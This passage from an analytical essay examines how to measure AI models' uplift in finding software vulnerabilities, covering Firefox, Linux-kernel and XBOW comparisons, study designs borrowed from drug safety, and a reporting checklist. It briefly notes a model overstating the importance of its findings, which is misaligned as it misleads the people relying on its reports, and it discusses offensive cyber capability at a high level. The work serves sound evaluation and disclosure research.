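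Epoch AI concludes that the practical size of the advance in discovery is unclear. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies mostly in fewer false reports and better ranking of severity, which save people time. It also argues that earlier models were already very good at discovery, citing AISLE's test and the single vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in curl. Both are weaker evidence than they seem, because AISLE's models recognised flaws in code that people had already isolated, and later searches found many more vulnerabilities in curl. These objections make it less certain that older models could have matched Mythos Preview at discovery, but they don't establish that it was a large advance.

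### Firefox

The Firefox counts look more like a direct comparison, because one project assessed the findings of two successive models from the same company. Pesoli gives the severity of each set. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them (64%) high severity. Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs in Firefox 150, of which 180 (66%) were high severity. The total rose 12-fold, but the share of high-severity bugs hardly changed. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Either a better model or a bigger search could find more bugs of the same kinds.

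Mozilla's account of the Firefox 150 work, as Pesoli summarises it, describes much more than a model:

- Harness: Mozilla built an agentic harness on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, which generated new test cases as the search went on.
- Scale: the harness ran many searches in parallel. Two weeks of calendar time can therefore represent a small budget or an enormous one.
- Triage: the system removed duplicates and passed findings into Mozilla's bug tracker for assessment.
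- Fixing: Mozilla connected the search to the work of validating patches and putting them into releases. A project that can process more reports can also credit more bugs to the model that found them.

Mozilla's earlier fixes would tend to lower Mythos Preview's count, while these changes would tend to raise it.

In the DeepBinary experiments, tripling GPT-6 Sol's token budget raised its count 2.3-fold, and adding a disassembler server to its harness raised the count threefold. If Mozilla's budget and harness had made equally large differences, they would together account for a factor of about 7 in the 12-fold gap, leaving a factor of 1.8 for the model and everything else. The targets and tools were quite different, so 1.8 isn't an estimate of the model's uplift in Firefox, but a 12-fold gap can arise without a 12-fold better model.

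The number of bugs from other sources could help separate the explanations. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, so if that total includes all 271 from Mythos Preview, 152 came from elsewhere. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, meaning an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. If Mozilla normally fixes about 150 bugs from other sources a month, the increase is specific to the Mythos Preview search. If it normally fixes 20, Mozilla was probably putting more effort into security overall, or people were finding bugs with other new tools.

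### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an autonomous pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. Groups of agents, which OpenAI calls scouts and analysts, did the searching. Later stages validated the vulnerabilities, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. One run validated 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use.

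These figures are more informative than most. They cover the cost of a whole campaign, so nobody could pick out a lucky run in hindsight, and a working exploit is a demanding check because it either gives the attacker control or doesn't. In *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, Kovacs (2026) reports an average cost of roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. The $1.2 million total excludes staff time and the cost of developing the pipeline.

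According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, which leaves about 630 that were not public. OpenAI's models had also found and patched critical vulnerabilities in the kernel before, according to its June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026). The November model may therefore have had somewhat fewer flaws left to find, but it could also have benefited from what the engineers had learned.

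OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. For the main comparison, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and developed exploits for 948. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, exploited 166 in the same research harness.

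The two models used the same harness, but their runs may not have cost the same. If Sol's run also cost $1.2 million, it cost about $7,200 per exploited flaw, far more than GPT-6 Cyber's. If Sol's run cost $210,000, the two models had about the same cost per flaw, and the 5.7-fold gap could come largely from spending, provided that Sol would have kept finding flaws at the same rate with more spending.

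The comparison also combines discovery with exploitation, because the 948 and the 166 are both counts of exploited vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced another 776 that it didn't exploit. Suppose Sol had reproduced 1,000 vulnerabilities, including the 166 it exploited. The published ratio would still be 5.7, but GPT-6 Cyber would have found only 1.7 times as many reproducible vulnerabilities as Sol.

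Refusals could be another reason for Sol's low count. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced security requests, including some involving privilege escalation. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Sol didn't refuse everything in the Linux experiment, since it produced 166 exploits. But if OpenAI ran the ordinary version, some of the gap may be due to refusals.

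GPT-5.6-Cyber would have been a fairer model to compare against for that reason. Strike, a security company, says in *GPT‑5.6‑Cyber* that OpenAI used the model to report more than 400 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system, which Strike doesn't name. Bot Mutiny also gives both models' scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about.

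| Comparator | Test | GPT-6 Cyber | Comparator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux, same harness | 948 | 166 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Linux, against an unnamed kernel | 948 | over 400 | under 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym | 48.5% | 32.1% | 1.5 |

The middle row is a rough guide at best, because the kernels, budgets and harnesses may all differ. The last row measures exploitation only. Still, GPT-6 Cyber's lead is much smaller against a model that was also trained for security work, so the 5.7 shouldn't be read as the gain from one model generation to the next. A single run on a single kernel is also weak evidence of how large the gap would be on other software.

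### XBOW's test

XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, came closest to a matched comparison. It tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation before the public announcement. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. Each model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if XBOW's system validated a way to act on the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

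The harness, targets and checks were much the same for both models. The flaws were already known, so a newer model might have seen more of them in training. XBOW also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the model needs a system like XBOW's to reach its full potential.

The increase in findings from a 42% cut in misses depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed 50 out of 100, Mythos Preview would miss 29 and find 71, which is 42% more than the 50 that Opus 4.6 found. If Opus 4.6 missed only 10, Mythos Preview would miss about 6 and find about 94, which is about 5% more than 90.

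XBOW also reports the odds of discovery, meaning hits divided by misses. In its chart, as The Decoder describes it, Mythos Preview's odds are near 11, those of GPT-5.5 are about 7.5, and those of Opus 4.6 and other earlier models are between 2 and 5. To turn odds into the share of flaws found:

share found = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Mythos Preview therefore found about 92% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 about 88%, and the earlier models between 67% and 83%. Odds make differences between high success rates look larger, which is useful when most models pass most cases. But a buyer choosing between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would see a difference of about four flaws in every hundred.

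The unit of the budget also changes the result. An action can be a small step or a long script, so 80 actions by one model may not equal 80 by another. XBOW left Opus 4.7 out of one chart because that model interacts with its system in an unusual way. When Ziegler's team measured the budget in output tokens instead, Mythos Preview's advantage became clearer. When they measured it in estimated dollars, assuming that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and a different model given more time could be more accurate for less money.

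pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis that Ziegler cites, makes a similar point about AISI's simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 almost tied with Mythos Preview in the average number of steps completed, and some models cost much less per token than others. For a security team with a fixed sum to spend on web applications, XBOW's results favour trying GPT-5.5 first. They support the 42% figure as a measure of model uplift over Opus 4.6 in XBOW's harness at 80 actions, and the larger figure with source code shows that even this uplift depends on what the harness provides.

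XBOW's results only partly support Epoch AI's view of where Mythos Preview's advantage lies. Mythos Preview was better than many earlier models at rejecting false reports, but it sometimes rejected real flaws too because it applied the written criteria too literally. It also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, which is hard to reconcile with a clear improvement in ranking severity.

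### The active-comparator new-user design

Drug-safety researchers often have to compare treatments without a trial. Once a drug is on sale, they study the medical records of patients who chose their treatment with their doctors. The active-comparator new-user design reduces the bias from those choices.

To check whether a drug is harmful, researchers compare people who take it with people who take another drug for the same condition. Someone on a blood-pressure drug is usually less healthy than someone on nothing, so comparing them can make a harmless drug look dangerous. People on different blood-pressure drugs are more alike.

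Researchers also include only people who are starting one of the drugs after a period, such as a year, of taking neither, and they count outcomes for both groups from the first prescription. Long-term users are a selected group because people who reacted badly early on have already stopped taking the drug or died. The best-known example of this problem is hormone therapy after the menopause. Observational studies, many of which included long-term users, suggested that it protected against heart disease. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that a common combination of hormones slightly increased the risk, especially in the first year.

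Finally, researchers adjust for differences that existed before treatment began. They often use a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would receive one drug and not the other. Comparing people with similar scores balances the characteristics in the records, but not any that the records leave out.

The software equivalent of a long-term user is an organisation whose earlier AI scans have already depleted its code.

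### Using staggered access to a model

Restricted releases create some of the conditions for such a study, because organisations get access at different times. In early May 2026, about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was giving vetted defenders models with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A study could work as follows:

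1. Include organisations that are starting to search their code with AI and haven't done so in the past year.
2. Compare those that start with the restricted model with those that start in the same month with the best model available to them.
3. Record what each organisation was like beforehand, including the size of its code, its past vulnerability counts, its security staff and its planned AI budget.
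4. Match or weight the organisations so that the two groups are similar in these respects.
5. Count confirmed findings for six months from each organisation's first campaign, and log what it spends. Keep every organisation in its original group, even if it switches models.

Perhaps few organisations still meet the first condition, because so many now use AI scanners. Requiring a shorter gap would let more organisations qualify, but some of these would already have had their easy bugs removed.

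If nobody can find enough organisations that started with another model, those still waiting for access can serve as the control group. Suppose organisations with early access go from 10 serious vulnerabilities a month to 36, while similar organisations on the waiting list go from 10 to 22 over the same months. The estimated effect of early access is:

(36 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 14

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect both groups, such as a new fuzzer or a general rush to fix bugs. It assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without early access. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups' counts moved together in the months before access began.

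Whether a delay in access allows a fair comparison depends on its cause. If Anthropic gave access first to the organisations with the most important software, those may also be the ones that were about to spend more on security. A delay imposed from outside is more useful. Axios reports, for example, that the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access to Mythos. If such a request holds up a whole group of applicants regardless of their circumstances, the applicants just before and just after the cut-off should be fairly similar. A company that can't admit everyone at once could do better still by admitting applicants in random order, which would turn the waiting list into a randomised trial.

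If early access comes with free credits, the 14 extra vulnerabilities found by organisations with early access would be the joint effect of the model and the credits, even if organisations got access in a random order. The company could separate the two effects by giving organisations on the waiting list the same credits for an older model.

Several other gaps would remain:

- The groups would mix. Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model, and the waiting organisations would probably use whatever they could get, which would shrink the estimated effect.
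- One organisation's search can change another's results. If an early user finds a flaw in a shared library, its developers may fix it before a later user searches the same code.
- Public records would miss flaws that companies fix quietly in their own systems, and would count others months after discovery. Organisations would have to share internal dates and counts.
- The first six months would include many easy bugs that had built up over years, so the effect might not last.
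- A few dozen organisations would give imprecise estimates, especially if two or three of them account for most of the findings.

These data are also about defenders, who have the source code, help from their own engineers and a reason to report what they find. An attacker would search different targets with a different harness and keep the results secret. Even a reliable estimate of how much Mythos Preview helped 40 companies would therefore not measure how much it would help someone trying to break into them.

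## What a report of the comparison should contain

Developers could have filled many of the gaps in the published claims with one sentence each. For example, OpenAI could have stated what GPT-5.6 Sol's run on the Linux kernel cost, and Anthropic could have given the budget and triage hours behind each Firefox count. Medical researchers used to leave out similar details, and many journals now use a checklist to prompt researchers for them.

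### Two standards to build on

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. It has 30 items and a diagram that shows how many patients reached each stage. It replaces the 2010 version and adds items on data sharing, the authors' financial interests and the treatment each group actually received.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, which found that trial reports were more complete on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist. Those journals may have attracted more careful researchers, so the review doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference.

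Under the CONSORT extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, researchers also report the margin, the reason for it and a sample size based on it. They compare their outcomes with those of the trials that showed the comparator works, which helps readers judge the constancy assumption. The extension dates from 2006, and its current version still builds on the 2010 checklist. Hopewell and colleagues plan to align CONSORT's extensions with the new checklist and recommend the existing versions until then.

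For AI, the closest equivalent is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria range from the threat a test addresses to the interpretation of its results, and an assessor gives each one a full point, half a point or nothing. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), assesses three developers' reports against these criteria.

STREAM's criteria cover only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its developers wrote in August 2025 that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but they don't appear to have published a cyber version as of December 2026.

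For AI evaluations more generally, NIST's AI centre has released draft best practices for automated benchmark tests and invited public comment (NIST, 2026). ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result.

CONSORT and STREAM deal only with reporting. A report can meet every item in either standard and still describe a badly designed study.

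### The checklist

The last column shows where each item comes from. "New" marks a proposal that goes beyond both standards.

| Item | What to state | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and comparator | The estimand, the reason for the comparator, and whether the claim is superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority | A weak comparator inflates uplift | CONSORT |
| Models and access | Exact versions, active safeguards, access tier and run dates for every arm | Updates and refusals can change a yield | STREAM; new for access tier and run dates |
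| Budget | Unit, cap, actual spending and the whole yield curve | The leader can change with the unit or the budget | STREAM for the cap; AISI for the curve; new for actual spending |
| Harness and tuning | Prompts, tools and an effort log for each model | Extra tuning can look like a better model | STREAM for methods; new for a log per model |
| Targets | Population, sampling rule, pinned versions and earlier AI scans | Earlier searches remove easy flaws | CONSORT and STREAM for selection; new for earlier scans |
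| Triage | Who checked, what they knew about each report's source, the rules for rejection and duplicates, and hours per arm | More checking raises the count | CONSORT for blinding; STREAM for grading; new for hours |
| All runs | Every planned campaign, including refusals and crashes, with its cost | Dropping failures can reverse a result | CONSORT and STREAM; new for cost |
| Estimate | Each arm's yield, the difference, the ratio and an interval that allows for clustering by target | A bare total hides the role of chance | CONSORT and STREAM; new for clustering by target |
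| Margin | Its size, the reason for it and the date the team set it | A margin chosen later can turn a failure into a success | CONSORT extension; new for the date |
| Departures from plan | Each change, with its date and reason | Readers can't otherwise spot a convenient change | CONSORT |
| Interests | Who paid, who ran the study and who built any automated judge | A judge may favour its maker's model | CONSORT; new for the judge |

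All of this should be in one document. STREAM gives no credit for information that a developer has published elsewhere, because readers may miss it.

For a no-worse claim, the report should also include a chart of the interval against the margin. The CONSORT extension recommends one, but *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* found such a chart in fewer than a quarter of the studies it reviewed. The paper describes a 2021 trial which concluded that the heart drug bisoprolol was non-inferior to a placebo. The margin was a fall of about 1.38, but the interval ran from −1.67 to +2.49, so the trial hadn't ruled out a larger fall. The published interval may contain a misprint, but a chart would have made the problem obvious either way.

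### How rarely researchers report compute

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews comparisons between language-based models and specialised machine-learning models on structured data, such as tables, graphs and time series. Of the twelve comparisons it relies on most, only four reported or controlled the compute budget.

In one study that Rezaee describes, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems. The simplified systems were at least as accurate as the originals and took up to 1,000 times less time to train and run. A table of accuracy scores alone would not have shown that saving. In four of the twelve comparisons, one side also had information that the other lacked. The equivalent in vulnerability discovery would be showing the faulty function to only one of two models.

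The twelve are not a random sample and come from a different field, so they can't show how often vulnerability studies leave out compute. Some evaluations of AI agents also omit token budgets. The published limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were in time or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate equivalent token budgets from their own runs.

A report comparing vulnerability discovery should be disqualified if it omits token or time limits, because nobody can interpret the uplift without them. STREAM requires these limits only for full credit on elicitation, so a report can earn half a point without them. That may be reasonable for a multiple-choice biology test.

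### A flow diagram from campaigns to findings

CONSORT's diagram shows the progress of two groups of patients through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. A vulnerability study can use the same layout to show first campaigns and then candidate reports instead of patients.

In this invented example, a team draws 26 targets and drops two that won't build. Each model then searches the remaining 24 twice. Each row of the table would appear in the diagram as two boxes, one for each arm.

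| Stage | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns planned | 48 | 48 |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 4 |
| Completed, including reruns after server faults | 48 | 44 |
| Candidate reports | 220 | 300 |
| Still unchecked when triage hours ran out | 22 | 30 |
| Rejected as false | 60 | 50 |
| Could not reproduce | 28 | 40 |
| Duplicates within a campaign | 30 | 60 |
| **Confirmed findings** | **80** | **120** |

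The uplift is 120 ÷ 80 = 1.5 if refused campaigns count as zero. For completed campaigns only, it is 2.73 ÷ 1.67, or about 1.6, from the same table. If every report that the triagers could not reproduce had described a real and distinct flaw, the ratio would be 160 ÷ 108, or about 1.5, so excluding those reports has little effect on the result.

The row for unchecked reports matters too, because the final counts alone don't show whether leaving reports unread changed the uplift. The triagers worked through one shuffled queue, so they left a tenth of each arm's reports unread, and this didn't affect the uplift. Suppose they had instead read all the older model's reports first, and the 52 unread reports had all come from the newer model. At the same confirmation rates, the counts would have been about 89 and 110, and the uplift would have fallen to 1.2.

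The diagram should also show the resources each stage used. A refused campaign may have used tokens before it stopped, and rejected reports take up triage hours.

### Registering the plan in advance

A team registers a study by depositing its plan with a public registry or another outside body that records the date. The plan fixes the choices that the team could otherwise adjust after seeing the results, such as the headline budget, the severity weights and the margin. The team can still change these choices later, but readers will be able to see the changes.

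Registration helps only if the plan is specific. Leading medical journals have required trials to be registered since 2005, yet the registered plans often omit the non-inferiority margin. In *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025) found that only 30 of 327 non-inferiority trials (9.2%) first posted on this American registry in 2022 or 2023 gave the margin at registration. In an older group of 266 trials, only 3.0% did, although 94.2% of the non-inferiority publications from that group gave one. Readers of those papers usually can't tell from the registry whether the margin was set before the results were known.

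Reinaud and colleagues did not search the trials' full protocols, which may have included more of the margins. They found that, of 212 older trials with a publication, three were registered as non-inferiority trials but published as superiority trials, and one was published as an equivalence trial. They recommend that registries require the trial type and the margin. A registration form for AI comparisons should require these too, along with the budget unit and the cap.

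For an AI study, the team should also list every pilot run it has already seen, because a plan written after a revealing pilot was only partly made in advance. It should also say what it will do if a provider updates or withdraws a model during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model versions, prompts, settings and departures from the plan among the details that researchers often leave out.

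### Publishing while flaws are unpatched

A complete report would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws. The team can publish the counts, costs, severity levels and flow diagram immediately, and withhold the flaws' locations and the test programs until developers have released fixes. Even a count for a named program could help attackers decide where to look, so the team may have to withhold some program names too.

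The wait for patches can be long, since maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by late May 2026. So it makes sense for the team to release details one finding at a time and set a date by which it will account for the rest.

In the meantime, a cryptographic commitment lets the team prove later that it hasn't altered its findings:

1. The team writes each candidate report and its verdict in a separate file, and adds a long random number.
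2. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns the contents into a short string of characters. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and finding another file with the same string should be infeasible.
3. It publishes all the strings with its first report.
4. When a developer has fixed a flaw, the team releases that file. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the strings.

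Without the random number, an attacker who suspected a particular flaw could hash likely descriptions of it and look for a match.

A commitment shows only that the team had a file on a certain date, not that the flaw is real or that the comparison was fair. A team could also choose not to reveal embarrassing files, so the strings should cover rejected reports as well as confirmed ones, and the team should eventually account for every string.

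A trusted outside checker can fill some of these gaps before the patches are ready. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers can omit sensitive details without losing credit if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For a vulnerability study, the checker could replay a random sample of accepted and rejected reports from each arm, match the files to the published strings and compare the spending logs with the stated budgets. The checker should have no financial interest in either model and needs good security, because attackers may try to steal the collection of unpatched flaws.

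### Marginal uplift and absolute danger

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reviews how these frameworks treat cyber risk. According to the Forum, many of them anticipate capabilities that could tip the balance between attackers and defenders in the attackers' favour.

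A matched comparison doesn't show whether a model has reached that point. It measures marginal uplift, the gain over another model at the same budget, while a threshold may concern what a well-funded attacker could do with the model in absolute terms. For example, a framework might require restrictions once a model can find 50 serious flaws in a set of targets for $1 million.

- The old model finds 45 and the new one finds 54. The uplift is only 1.2, but the new model crosses the threshold.
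- The old model finds 4 and the new one finds 20. The uplift is fivefold, but the new model is well below the threshold.

The argument for looking only at the marginal figure is strong when the older model is freely downloadable. If attackers can already use a model that finds 45 flaws, restricting one that finds 54 does little to stop them and deprives defenders of a better tool. The argument is weaker when a company could still withdraw the older model or tighten its safeguards. The marginal figure can also hide how much capability has grown over several releases if developers compare each release only with the last.

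The absolute figure also has problems. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and the count depends on how many of the targets' flaws have already been found, so a better model may find fewer flaws than its predecessor did a year earlier.

A report should therefore give both figures. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for comparing model generations. They also say both ends of the compute range matter, because results at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve and results at small budgets show what people with less money could do.

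The team can report both the uplift and the absolute result without doubling the compute by running both models up to a shared cap, then continuing only the new model to the attacker's budget. The extra findings count toward the absolute result but not the uplift, because the old model was not run past the cap. For the absolute result, the team should also use the best harness it can build and, where possible, a version of the model without safeguards.

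Both kinds of evidence are also relevant to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess risks including cyber offence and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires an absolute judgement. But they can forgo outside evaluators for a particular risk if their model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. A matched comparison with a margin set in advance would be good evidence of this.

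Whichever figure a decision relies on, the developer should set in advance what result would change the decision, and the report should include it. STREAM's criteria cover the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer set them before the test. They also cover how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among the reviewers. For example, a developer using the threshold of 50 could register that it will treat the capability as absent only if the upper end of the interval is below 50 at $1 million. If the interval ran from 38 to 61, the developer would have to run more campaigns or apply the restrictions.
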